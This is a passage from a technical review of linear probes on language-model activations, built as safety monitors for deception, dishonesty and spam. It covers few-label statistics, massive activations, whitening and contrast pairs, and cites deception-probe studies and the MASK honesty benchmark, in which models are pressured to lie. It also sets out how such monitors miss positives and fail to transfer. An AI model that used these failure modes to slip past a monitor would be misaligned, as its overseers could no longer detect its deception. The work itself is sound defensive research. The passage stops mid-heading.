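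If the labels are balanced and carry no information, the transition is at n = 2d, which agrees with Cover's count. A real signal moves it to a larger n, because classes that differ are easier to separate. Unequal classes also move it to a larger n. When 90% of the labels are the same and carry no information, the transition is at d/n = 0.255, or almost four labels per coordinate. In simulations with 4,000 examples and the same imbalance, a finite solution existed in every run with d/n below 0.24 and in none above 0.28. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to elliptical distributions, a family that includes Kent's coin-toss example.

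For a model with 4,096 coordinates, the transition therefore needs at least 8,192 labels, and usually far more. In the worked example with Δ = 64, where the classes barely overlap along μ, a similar calculation gives tens of millions of labels. Gao and colleagues fitted a linear SVM to real activations from 28 layers on six data sets, and it separated the training classes in 152 of the 168 cases. They treat this figure as a diagnostic rather than an exact count because some fits did not converge.

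### Why more labels can make an unpenalised probe worse

Near the transition, a fit with little or no penalty becomes unstable. The reason is clearest for least squares. With slightly fewer labels than coordinates, the probe can still match every label exactly, but with almost no freedom in the choice of weights. The match depends on directions in which the training examples hardly vary, so the weights have to be very large. Small weights are enough when there are far fewer labels. The weights also stay moderate when there are far more, because least squares then no longer fits every label exactly.

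Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, derive the size of this effect for linear regression. The noise in the fit is multiplied by 1/(γ − 1) when γ is above 1 and by γ/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1, where γ = d/n. At d = 4,096, the factor is 1 with 2,048 labels, about 42 with 4,000, and 1 again with 8,192. A researcher who doubled a data set from 2,000 to 4,000 labels could therefore get a much worse probe. For logistic regression, *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* finds a cusp in the test error at the separability transition instead of at n = d.

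A ridge penalty prevents this by keeping the weights small. *High Dimensional Binary Classification under Label Shift* (2022) shows this for LDA with unequal classes. With a penalty of 0.0001, the error goes through a phase transition as the ratio of the class sizes changes. With a penalty of 1, the transition disappears, although the error still falls at first and then rises as one class becomes larger than the other.

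Another remedy is to reduce the number of coordinates. Njaradi and colleagues use unlabelled data to find the m directions with the most variance and train the probe on those alone, which moves the peak to n = m. Unlabelled activations take little effort to collect, so a monitor's developer could easily do this. Under the theory, keeping only a few directions helps when unlabelled data are plentiful, labels are scarce and the signal lies in the high-variance directions.

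On a film-review sentiment task with the Pythia language models, compression (discarding low-variance directions) helped when there were 2,000 labels, especially for models with longer pretraining. With about 100 labels, the best probes kept many directions, although a simple reading of the theory would favour the strongest compression there. Njaradi and colleagues attribute this to weak alignment between the sentiment signal and the directions of highest variance. That alignment is hard to check with few labels, which makes compression risky in that setting.

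### Ridge probes on six language models

RAPTOR, Gao and colleagues' method, is ordinary ridge logistic regression with λ chosen by validation accuracy. It standardises each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, tries 100 values of λ spanning six orders of magnitude, and refits with the best one on the training and validation data together.

They tested it on six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each of six data sets, they trained a probe on the last token's activation at every layer. They used 64% of the data for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing, and repeated this with five random splits. The table averages their results over the six models, at the layer with the best validation accuracy.

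| Data set | RAPTOR | Fixed penalty | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities (factual statements) | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| STSA (sentiment) | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.0% |
| Sarcasm (news headlines) | 92.6% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| CounterFact (factual statements) | 84.3% | 80.0% | 79.8% |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 76.1% | 70.2% | 69.9% |
| Common (common claims) | 73.4% | 67.1% | 69.9% |
| All six | 86.64% | 83.56% | 82.68% |

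Tuning λ improved performance by 3.08 percentage points over a fixed penalty of one divided by the number of training examples. The gain was almost zero on the easiest task and about six points on the two hardest. On common claims, the fixed penalty performed worse than the mean difference, so a badly chosen λ can give worse results than a method with nothing to tune.

RAPTOR's lead of 3.96 points over the mean-difference probe doesn't come from its penalty alone, because RAPTOR also rescaled the coordinates and fitted its threshold. The mean-difference probe used the original coordinates and a threshold at the midpoint. Rescaling reduces the influence of noisy coordinates, whatever λ is.

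The nonlinear method xRFM averaged 86.37%, so giving up linearity brought no overall gain. On CounterFact, RAPTOR led xRFM by 1.94 points when statements about the same subject could appear in both the training and test sets, but by only 0.01 points when Gao and colleagues kept all statements about a subject in the same set.

They also measured how much the weight vector changes when some training data are missing. For each of 18 combinations of model and data set, they trained 20 probes per layer, each time leaving out a random 20% of the examples, and averaged the cosine between the resulting directions. The median was 0.90 for RAPTOR, 0.81 for the fixed penalty, 0.70 for xRFM and 0.99 for the mean difference, which was also the least accurate. This fits the theory's account of the penalty, in which the mean difference is the least noisy estimator but ignores the covariance.

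These cosines can't show how close a probe is to the true direction. Two random selections of 80% of the data share most of their examples and therefore most of their noise. Even if the labels were meaningless, two mean-difference probes trained this way would have a cosine of about 0.8. The formula for independent probes applies only when the training sets are separate, and using separate sets would give a much stricter test.

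### How closely the theory matched real activations

Gao and colleagues compared the theory with real activations in 12 cases, using two models, three data sets and two layers of each model. In each case they trained probes on six fractions of the data and compared measured with predicted accuracy. The median rank correlation between measured and predicted accuracy was 0.86 (range 0.60 to 1.00), and the median linear correlation was 0.90.

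This is weaker support than it may seem. Gao and colleagues estimated a and s from the scores of the trained probe and of a second classifier that stood in for the teacher, then put them into the accuracy formula, rather than predicting accuracy in advance from n/d and the signal strength. For each case, they report the λ that gave the highest rank correlation. Accuracy usually improves with more labels, so almost any prediction that also improves would correlate well with it over six points. The correlation could be high even if every prediction were ten percentage points too high.

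Gao and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends mainly on the ratio n/d rather than on n itself. But d was fixed within each case, so n and n/d always changed together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Separating them would require activations of clearly different widths with a similar signal and covariance. Gao and colleagues describe their theory's role as explanatory rather than prescriptive, which fairly describes what the experiment supports.

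### Which probe to use at each sample size

The choice depends largely on whether the noisy directions can be identified from the training set. Suppose one direction in the worked example, at 60 degrees to μ, has a variance of 401 instead of 1, or about 9% of the total variance. The mean-difference probe then has an average AUROC of about 0.6 with five examples per class. Even with unlimited labels it would reach only 0.71, because its scores would still include the noise from that direction.

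A researcher could estimate the noisy direction from the scatter within each class and remove it before taking the difference of the class means. Ridge LDA does something similar, but gradually. According to a formula that Njaradi and colleagues use, the estimated direction is typically about 49 degrees from the true one with ten labels, and removing it raises the AUROC only to about 0.65. With 100 labels, the error is about 18 degrees and the AUROC rises to about 0.97.

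With ten labels, the theory supports using the mean-difference probe or a logistic probe with a very strong penalty, which is nearly the same thing. This advice is fairly firm, mainly because the alternatives need information that ten labels can't provide. The probe may still be poor, since one strong noisy direction can ruin all of these probes.

At around a hundred labels, ridge LDA or ridge logistic regression with a strong but finite penalty should in theory work best, as long as some directions are much noisier than others. If the noise is nearly uniform, the mean difference should still work as well as any other method. This advice is tentative because the penalty strength, λ, is hard to choose. Holding out 16% of 100 labels gives 16 validation examples. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is then ten percentage points, more than three times the average gain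 from tuning in RAPTOR's experiments. Cross-validation makes better use of the data, but a fixed strong penalty is a reasonable fallback.

With several thousand labels, a tuned ridge probe is the clear choice, and both the theory and the experiments on six models support it. The choice of loss function matters less than whether there is a penalty, especially when the number of labels is close to the number of dimensions.

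All of this assumes that the number of labels grows in both classes together, but a safety monitor may have thousands of negatives and only five positives. The probe can still estimate the noisy directions from the negatives if both classes share those directions. In the example with one noisy direction, the mean-difference probe has an AUROC of about 0.65 with five positives and 1,750 negatives. Estimating the noisy direction from the negatives and removing it raises the AUROC to about 0.87. A large number of ordinary conversations can therefore help much more than the mean-difference formula suggests, if the probe uses them to estimate the covariance as well as the mean.

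## Which of the theory's assumptions do language-model activations break?

The error formulas so far assume that variance is spread over thousands of directions, that the noise is roughly Gaussian and that training examples are drawn independently. Language-model activations break all three assumptions. A dominant noisy direction or a repeated template makes a few-label probe less accurate than the formulas predict, while rare outlier tokens and matched pairs of examples can make it more accurate.

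### How one direction can dominate

Aoshima and Yata measure how far a single direction dominates with the ratio

λ₁² / tr(Σ²)

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ, meaning the variance along the direction that varies most. Call it the spike ratio. It lies between 0 and 1, and they call a covariance strongly spiked if the ratio stays above zero as d grows.

Because the spike ratio uses squared variances, a direction can dominate it while holding very little of the total variance. If d = 4,096 and every other direction has variance 1, a direction with variance 64 contributes as much to tr(Σ²) as all the others together, although it holds only 1.5% of the total variance. In Aoshima and Yata's myeloma data, which cover 12,625 genes, the leading direction holds less than 4% of the variance in each class, but the spike ratio is about 0.28. In one class of their lymphoma data, the leading direction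 holds 39% of the variance and the spike ratio is 0.96.

Now give one direction in the balanced example a variance of 100, and suppose it carries no signal. It holds about 2.4% of the total variance, but tr(Σ²) rises from 4,096 to 14,095 and the spike ratio is 0.71. With five examples per class,

AUROC ≈ Φ( 64 / √(2 × (64 + 5,638)) ) ≈ Φ(0.60) ≈ 0.73

compared with 0.86 before. The effective dimension is still about 1,250, so the angles between noise vectors vary by only 1.6 degrees and the simplex looks almost intact.

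The figure of 0.73 is slightly too low because the formula uses the average of wᵀΣw over training sets, and that quantity varies a lot here. It varies because the ten training examples determine, by chance, how much of the noisy direction ends up in the weight vector. Averaging the AUROC itself over training sets gives about 0.77. The best tenth of training sets give about 0.86, as they would without the noisy direction, and the worst tenth give less than 0.66. A researcher who assumes equal variances will therefore overestimate how well the average probe performs and be far too confident about any particular probe.

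Aoshima and Yata's normal approximation for the error rate also fails under a strong spike. Most of the scatter in the scores then comes from the new example's position along the noisy direction multiplied by the estimation error from the training set along that direction. Over many training sets, this product of two Gaussian variables has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Perfect classification in the limit also becomes harder, because Δ√n_min has to grow faster than λ₁ instead of √d.

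### Measured spectra

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured the variance of token activations in ten models on Wikipedia text. In the middle layer, the leading direction accounted for between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance. Even 70% implies a spike ratio of at least 0.84 and an effective dimension of about two.

The cause is a few very large values known as massive activations. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, count a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. At the first token of a text, Llama-3.1-8B has a value of about −300 in coordinate 788, and Qwen2.5-7B has one of about −9,000 in coordinate 458. These coordinates are the same for every text. The massive values first appear in an early layer and persist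 until the last few layers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.

This explains why the spike depends so much on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, the leading direction accounted for 94% of the variance at layer 3 and 93% at layer 12, but only 11% at the final layer. In the smaller Pythia-160M, it accounted for 5% in the input embeddings and 93% by layer 3. In copies with random weights, it accounted for no more than about 5% at any layer, so training produces the spike.

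It also depends on which tokens the researcher includes. The table gives the leading direction's share of the variance in Delisle and Tan's measurements. This share limits the effective dimension, and the last column gives the range it allows when the researcher excludes special tokens, such as the marker that some models place before a text.

| Model | All tokens | Without first token | Also without special tokens | Possible effective dimension |
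|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 26 to 370 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35 to 960 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% | 7 to 45 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 1.0 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out one token per text almost removes the spike. That doesn't work for Qwen-2.5-7B, but discarding unusually long activation vectors might. In the related Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of activations that were more than five times the median length. This reduced the leading share from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7 and from 99.1% to 2.5% at layer 18.

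These cleaned-up shares are close to the 2.4% in the worked example, so a realistic guess is that a leftover spike can lower AUROC by about 0.1. Real activations also have other large directions. In *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026), 30 directions accounted for 40% to 90% of the variance in six models, even with every activation scaled to length 1. That study pooled all the layers, which probably makes the variance look more concentrated than it is within one layer.

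Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found a similar divide between model families. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few directions explained 90% or even 95% of the variance, whereas Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2 compressed their activations gradually. The largest activation they saw in Llama-3-8B was 30 to 40. This need not conflict with Raman and colleagues' −300, because Li and Subramani recorded activations only at words, and Llama's massive activations occur mostly at the marker before the text.

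Further down the spectrum, the variances come closer to meeting the theory's assumptions. Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, fitted power laws to the variances in models of up to 3.57 billion parameters. The exponents they plot from early in training range from roughly 0.6 to 1.0, which Jung and Marron's condition allows. But the fits start at the 100th direction or later, and the effective dimension depends mostly on the first few. Liu and colleagues also found that models trained to the same loss with different batch sizes had clearly different spectra, so a researcher can't assume that two models share a spectrum because they perform equally well.

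Changes in architecture may shrink the spikes without removing them. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) tested whether small language models would still develop massive activations if they had a separate, protected channel for the information they use to produce their output. The massive activations reappeared inside that channel. Normalising the vectors that the attention mechanism compares shrank them more, and in a model with 290 million parameters it cut the ratio of the largest coordinate's average magnitude to the median from 28.3 to 6.8.

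### Are activations close to random noise?

Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) claim in *EigenTrack* that the Marchenko–Pastur law closely approximates the eigenvalues of a window of activations. This law describes the sample covariance of pure noise with the same variance in every direction, so if they are right, the equal-variance formulas would apply to activations after all. They argue that the approximation holds because models normalise activations at every layer and training leaves the coordinates only weakly correlated.

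Delisle and Tan's figures show that this does not describe ordinary activations. Their Llama-3.1-8B sample has about 10,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each. For pure noise of that size, the law puts the largest eigenvalue at about 2.7 times the average eigenvalue, or 0.07% of the total variance. The measured share is about 40 times larger, even with the first token excluded.

The argument about normalisation is also weakened because a model typically normalises only the copy of the activation that enters each block, while a probe usually reads the version before normalisation. Normalising does help, since the final normalisation in Pythia-160M reduced the leading share from 64% to 6%, but pure noise would give less than 0.2%.

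Ettori and colleagues' own results support this. Their detector works because activations differ more from the random baseline during factual answers than during hallucinated ones. The baseline is useful for measuring structure, but it is a poor model of the noise in the activations a probe uses.

### Why a huge spike can be harmless

If the noise were Gaussian, a signal-free direction with 97% of the variance would reduce a five-example mean-difference probe to an AUROC of 0.50. Real probes do much better than chance on models where one direction has this much of the variance. Delisle and Tan trained logistic probes on four text-classification tasks, using averages over the first 64 tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy was 86.41% with the leading direction and 86.40% without it. In all eight models tested, removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Probes using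 the leading direction alone scored 38% to 40%, close to guessing.

A logistic probe needs more than ten labels to learn to give a useless direction almost no weight. But massive activations are rare, which limits the harm they do to a ten-label probe. Suppose the variance of 100 in the worked example comes from 1% of examples that lie 100 units out, while the rest have the usual variance of 1. About 90% of training sets then contain no outlier, and probes trained on them have an AUROC of about 0.86. A single outlier in the training set lowers this only to about 0.83, because 99% of new examples still have nothing unusual in that direction. The Gaussian case has the same covariance but an average AUROC of 0.77, so a prediction based on the measured covariance is too pessimistic when outliers are rare.

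Averaging over tokens spreads the outlier to every example. In a 100-token text, Llama's value of −300 at the first token adds −3 to the average of that coordinate, and in a 200-token text it adds −1.5. This contribution cancels in the mean difference if all texts have the same length, but otherwise the probe partly measures length. Leaving the outlier tokens out of the average is a simple fix that needs no labels.

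### Standardising, whitening and removing directions

Standardising each coordinate to variance 1, as RAPTOR does, works well when the noisy direction lies along a single coordinate, which is nearly true of massive activations. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, point out that standardising doesn't make the eigenvalues equal, because the coordinates stay correlated. If the noisy direction in the example is spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, each coordinate has a variance of about 1.02, so standardising changes almost nothing.

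Holstege and colleagues show that SVMs and ridge probes favour high-variance directions. A weight along a direction with variance 100 can be ten times smaller than one along a direction with variance 1 and still change the scores as much, so its ridge penalty is a hundred times smaller. Whitening removes this preference by rotating and rescaling the activations so that every direction has variance 1.

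Like LDA, whitening needs an estimate of the whole covariance matrix, and that estimate is unreliable when examples are scarce. Holstege and colleagues use a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts each estimated eigenvalue so that whitening inflates the noise less. A researcher can also estimate the covariance from thousands of unlabelled activations.

Even perfect whitening has a drawback, because it enlarges directions in which activations barely vary. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) measures this in CLIP ViT-L/14, an image encoder with 768 coordinates. The leading 95 directions accounted for 66% of the norm before whitening and 12% afterwards, so a signal in those directions shrinks too.

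Aoshima and Yata's remedy is to remove the leading directions of each class and apply the bias-corrected mean-difference rule to what remains. They estimated one to four such directions per class in their gene-expression data sets. The table compares the average AUROC under each remedy with five examples per class, assuming the researcher knows the covariance exactly. In the last row, the signal lies within 50 directions of variance 4, and the remedy in the last column removes all 50.

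| Position of noise and signal | No treatment | Standardised | Whitened | Leading directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy direction along one coordinate | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Noisy direction spread over all coordinates | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Signal within 50 high-variance directions, spread over all coordinates | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The right choice depends on where the signal is, and ten labels give little information about that. Measures of concentration don't help either. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) makes this point about IsoScore*, a rescaled effective dimension that doesn't depend on where the high-variance directions lie. In the worked example, the effective dimension is the same whether the variance-100 direction is perpendicular or parallel to μ, but a mean-difference probe with unlimited labels would have an AUROC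 of almost 1 in the perpendicular case and only 0.71 in the parallel case.

Evidence from real models is mixed on whether the signal lies along the main axes of variance. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the direction most relevant to predicting the next token was nearly perpendicular to those axes, with angles of 85 to 88 degrees on open-ended prompts in all ten models. However, in thousands of dimensions a random direction is also nearly perpendicular to any given axis, and a deception probe doesn't predict the next token. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), mean-difference probes lost almost no AUROC when restricted to the first 64 principal components, so those components carried nearly all the usable signal.

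Removing one direction that clearly comes from massive activations therefore seems safe, and Delisle and Tan's probe results support this, but removing dozens is risky. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) filters candidate components before training a deception probe, instead of automatically discarding the largest.

### One concept direction or many?

Hall and colleagues' theorems require Δ to grow with d, but a single model has a fixed width, so measurements on one model cannot test this. For a finite probe, a single concept direction can be enough if Δ is large compared with the noise.

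In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tried to count the directions that encode deception. They repeatedly trained a probe and removed its direction from the activations until accuracy fell to chance. That took about 20 rounds for Qwen 3B and nearly 100 for Qwen 14B and a 7B DeepSeek model.

But the number of rounds may exceed the number of deception directions. A noisy probe points mostly away from μ, so removing its direction leaves most of μ behind. Suppose the classes differ along a single direction, as in the worked example, and each round uses a mean-difference probe trained on 25 fresh examples per class. The first round removes only 16% of Δ, and after 20 rounds a new probe would still have an AUROC of about 0.69. These figures don't describe the experiment by Boxo and colleagues, who used logistic regression on one data set, but even a single direction could remain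 detectable after many rounds.

They also found that accuracy rose with model size, from about chance at 1.5 billion parameters to 70% to 80% above 7 billion, and over 90% in reasoning models. This would fit a Δ that grows with width, but the larger models' labels were probably also cleaner, because those models were better at producing the deceptive arguments they were asked for (79.2% of responses counted as deceptive for Qwen 14B and 66.5% for Qwen 1.5B).

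Having many directions does matter if different kinds of deception use different ones. Suppose four equally common kinds are in mutually perpendicular directions, each with Δ = 64 from honest answers. The average of all four is only Δ = 16 from honest answers. A probe trained on five positives of mixed kinds then has an AUROC of about 0.61, compared with 0.86 for a single kind. A researcher who measures Δ on one kind of lie and applies the formula to deception in general will greatly overestimate the probe's AUROC.

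There is some evidence for this kind of variety. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing a probe for each type of deception could improve it by up to 0.108. The larger figure comes from choosing the best probe after seeing the results, so part of it may be luck. However, the paper's tests on synthetic data suggest that it is achievable when the type is known in advance. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests the related idea that detecting deception requires a structured subspace instead of one direction. One of its probes uses two dimensions to separate whether a statement is true from whether it is phrased negatively.

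### When the shape of the noise matters

Many results in the proportional limit rely on Gaussian universality, the property that a classifier's error stays the same when Gaussian data with the same class means and covariances replace the real data. Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, worked out when it fails. They write an activation as a sum of independent factors,

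x = Σₖ (y sₖ + eₖ) vₖ

where y is +1 or −1 for the two classes, vₖ is the direction of factor k, eₖ is its noise and sₖ is its signal. A few factors are informative, meaning that sₖ is above zero, and the others contain only noise.

In the limit, the score of a new example behaves like

y m + σ g + Σₖ ψₖ eₖ

where g is a standard Gaussian variable, the sum covers only the informative factors, and m, σ and ψₖ depend on the training setup. The uninformative factors number in the thousands and each adds very little, so the central limit theorem makes their total Gaussian whatever their individual shapes. But there are only a few informative factors, and their weights ψₖ don't shrink as d grows, so the shape of their noise survives in the score. Mai and Liao prove that the error matches the Gaussian prediction if and only if the noise in the informative factors is Gaussian.

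The Gaussian formula can underestimate or overestimate a probe's performance. Suppose one informative factor has s = √2 and noise of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Positives have a value of 2.41 or 0.41 on this factor, and negatives have −2.41 or −0.41. A probe that used only this factor would make no errors, but the formula predicts an error rate of 7.9%. Now suppose a concept is strongly active in a fifth of the positives and absent from everything else. Even an ideal probe for it has an AUROC of only 0.60, because the other four-fifths of the positives look just like negatives. A Gaussian calculation with the same means and variances gives 0.69.

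The shape also affects which loss works best. Squared loss, which was best for Gaussian classes, produces the same classifier as it would on equivalent Gaussian data, so it can't exploit non-Gaussian factors. In a simulation with 800 examples in 200 dimensions, logistic loss did better than squared loss when the noise in one informative factor took only two values, but no better when all the noise was Gaussian. This is a reason to prefer ridge logistic regression to ridge LDA once labels are plentiful.

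This makes little difference with five labels per class. In the worked example, less than 4% of the variance in the scores comes from variation along μ, and the rest is the sum of thousands of small terms. With more labels, the training noise shrinks and the shape of the informative factors matters more. Dominant directions matter even with five labels per class, as the rare outliers showed, but Mai and Liao's assumptions exclude them by bounding every variance.

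Their theorem also doesn't cover random scaling, where the overall size of the noise varies randomly between examples, as in Kent's coin-toss example. Averaging tokens could easily produce this. If tokens were independent, a 50-token message would have four times the noise variance of a 200-token message. Suppose that in the worked example half the messages have variance 0.4 and half have 1.6, which keeps the average at 1. The AUROC hardly changes, at about 0.87, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate falls from 22% to 13% because the short, noisy negatives push the threshold up. So the Gaussian formula may predict AUROC well and still greatly overestimate recall.

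Classes that mix several topics also depart from the theory's assumptions. According to work that Mai and Liao review, a single Gaussian can replace a cloud of several clusters in the proportional limit, as long as the labels are unrelated to the cluster centres. With few labels, though, topic and label can be correlated by chance. If the examples come equally from two topics whose centres are 20 units apart in a direction perpendicular to μ, the variance in that direction is again about 100, and the average AUROC is 0.77. The AUROC is 0.86 when the positives and negatives contain the same number of examples from each topic, about 0.78 when the counts differ by one, and about 0.69 when they differ by two. About three-quarters of random training sets are unbalanced, but a researcher who picks the negatives can balance the topics.

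### Examples that depend on each other

Five transcripts of 200 tokens contain 1,000 activations, but they don't provide 1,000 independent examples. Tokens from one transcript share a topic, a speaker and a format. If n examples come in groups of m and the noise of two examples in the same group has correlation ρ, then the class mean is as noisy as the mean of

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent examples. With ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 tokens are worth about ten examples, and even with ρ = 0.1 they are worth only about 48. Using 1,000 per class in the AUROC formula would predict almost perfect ranking in the worked example, while ten per class gives 0.94.

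A shared template harms the threshold more than the ranking. If all five positives in the probe with 1,750 negatives use one template, and it accounts for 10% of their noise variance, the AUROC for new positives that don't use the template falls from 0.94 to about 0.90. The trace correction assumes that the noise in different positives is unrelated, but the template adds about 410 to the dot product of each pair, which raises the threshold by 205. The average new positive is then 173 below the threshold instead of 32 above it, so the probe misses almost all of them. Setting the threshold from held-out negatives avoids this problem.

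Synthetic examples are an extreme case of dependent samples. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write extra positives based on one to ten real spam emails. For their five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way worked best, raising AUROC by 0.026 and recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.104 on average, about as much as doubling the real examples. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, and some of the generated emails were very similar.

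Dependence alone can explain why the gains stop but not why performance falls, since near-copies of existing examples would leave the mean roughly where it was. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the probes start to fit the style of the generated text. This is plausible because, at a factor of 20, about 95% of the positives are synthetic, so the positive mean includes almost the full difference in style between GPT-4o-mini's text and real spam. Adding more examples from the same generator would not average out that difference.

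### Contrast pairs

Dependence can also help if each positive shares its noise with a negative, as in a contrast pair, which is two texts that are as similar as possible except for the behaviour of interest. Boxo and colleagues, for example, had models argue for both correct and incorrect answers to the same questions. Whatever the two texts share cancels when the probe subtracts the negative mean from the positive mean.

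If a fraction ρ of the noise variance is common to both members of a pair, equally in all directions, pairing multiplies the variance of the training noise by 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.8, five pairs in the worked example are equivalent to 25 independent examples per class, and the AUROC rises from 0.86 to 0.99. New examples don't have to be paired. If both members of each pair are about the same topic, pairing also cancels a large topic direction completely, which protects against some of the spikes that would otherwise ruin a mean-difference probe. A researcher who treats paired examples as independent will therefore overestimate the error.

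However, subtraction keeps everything that consistently differs between the two texts, including the instructions that produced them. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of prompts to study six aspects of how models represent their own situation. A single component accounted for at least 68% of the variation among the six mean differences, and the paper interprets it as a general signal that someone had modified the prompt. The weight vectors of trained probes were almost perpendicular to one another, with a largest cosine of 0.15 in Qwen3-235B. Training may have found six separate concepts, but noisy probes would also have cosines near zero.

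In Natarajan and colleagues' experiments, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in how well deception probes performed. More examples from one pair reduce the random noise but not the effect of that pair's wording. Spreading the same number of examples over several differently worded pairs would also average out some of the wording effect.

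## Do few-label experiments with safety probes match the predictions?

Tyagi and Heimersheim ran the experiment closest to the calculation for five positives and 1,750 negatives. They trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from 1 to 150 positives, with either an equal number of negatives or at least several hundred. The extra negatives raised AUROC by roughly the predicted amount, and the benefit shrank as the number of positives grew, also as predicted. Recall matched the predictions less well. Nobody appears to have tested the theory's most extreme prediction, that the midpoint threshold can miss every positive.

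### Extra negatives for spam and dishonesty

The spam probes read layer 20 of Gemma-2-9b, and Tyagi and Heimersheim tested them on held-out emails from Enron-Spam. The dishonesty probes read layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on questions from MASK, which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The MASK Benchmark* to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Neutral questions first establish the model's belief, then a second prompt pressures it to say something else, for example by telling it that the user's boss insists on a wrong date. On both tasks, Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the examples that the model seemed able to answer correctly.

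Their linear probe was ridge logistic regression with a fixed penalty and balanced class weights. They also tried attention probes, probes that compare an activation with the two class means, and probes on features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts an activation into a longer list of values, most of them zero. They trained each probe with ten random seeds and tested it on equal numbers of positives and negatives.

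The table gives the improvement from using 1,750 negatives (spam) or 340 (dishonesty) instead of one negative per positive. The measured figures are averages over the five probes with the highest AUROC. The last column gives the same averages for the mean-difference probe in the worked example, with d = 4,096, unit variances and Δ = 64.

| Positives | Measure | Spam | Dishonesty | Worked example |
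|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | AUROC | +0.045 | +0.055 | +0.065 |
| 1 to 10 | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | +0.093 | +0.034 | +0.20 |
| 50 to 150 | AUROC | +0.000 | +0.007 | under +0.001 |
| 50 to 150 | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | +0.015 | +0.041 | +0.01 |

The close match on AUROC is partly luck, because the worked example's Δ and variances are invented. But the formula sets an upper limit on the gain in AUROC that doesn't depend on them. If the two classes have the same covariance, unlimited negatives can at most halve the variance of the scores, which multiplies the number inside Φ by no more than √2. This can raise AUROC by at most 0.083, from 0.80 to 0.88. Both measured averages are below that limit. A ridge probe could in principle exceed it by using the negatives to find noisy directions, but there is no sign of this in the averages.

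This test is weak, because any gain between zero and 0.083 would have passed it. A stricter test would use the prediction that a probe trained on n positives and unlimited negatives ranks new examples as well as one trained on 2n positives and 2n negatives. This implies that the learning curve with many negatives is the balanced curve shifted left by a factor of two, whatever Δ and Σ are. Tyagi and Heimersheim have already trained the probes needed to check this, but the averages they report aren't enough to do it.

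When positives were scarce, recall improved much less than in the worked example. On MASK, it improved more with 50 to 150 positives than with 1 to 10. That can happen under the theory if the few-label probes start close to chance. With Gaussian scores, raising AUROC from 0.65 to 0.70 increases recall at a 1% false-positive rate only from about 4% to 6%, whereas raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 increases recall from 30% to 50%. Scores with heavier tails than a Gaussian would also reduce recall, as in the earlier example with short and long messages. The averages don't show which explanation is right.

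The extra negatives also did little to improve transfer. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives but lowered recall by 0.031.

The best amount of synthetic data depends on the type of probe. Tripling the number of positives worked best on average across all 13 designs, while doubling worked best for the five best probes. The probes that use class means got significantly worse with more synthetic examples, as the theory would suggest, because the generator's style shifts the class mean. The sparse-autoencoder probes kept improving even with 10 or 20 times as many positives.

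Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model and that success on it doesn't guarantee success on new and complex forms of misalignment. The same worry applies to many public safety data sets. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that probes on Qwen2.5-7B were already close to their ceiling on several of them with only 32 labels. They explain that the label can often be predicted from the words alone. In the theory's terms, Δ is large for such tasks, so we can learn little from them about how a probe would do on a behaviour with a weak signal.

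### How AUROC grows with the number of labels

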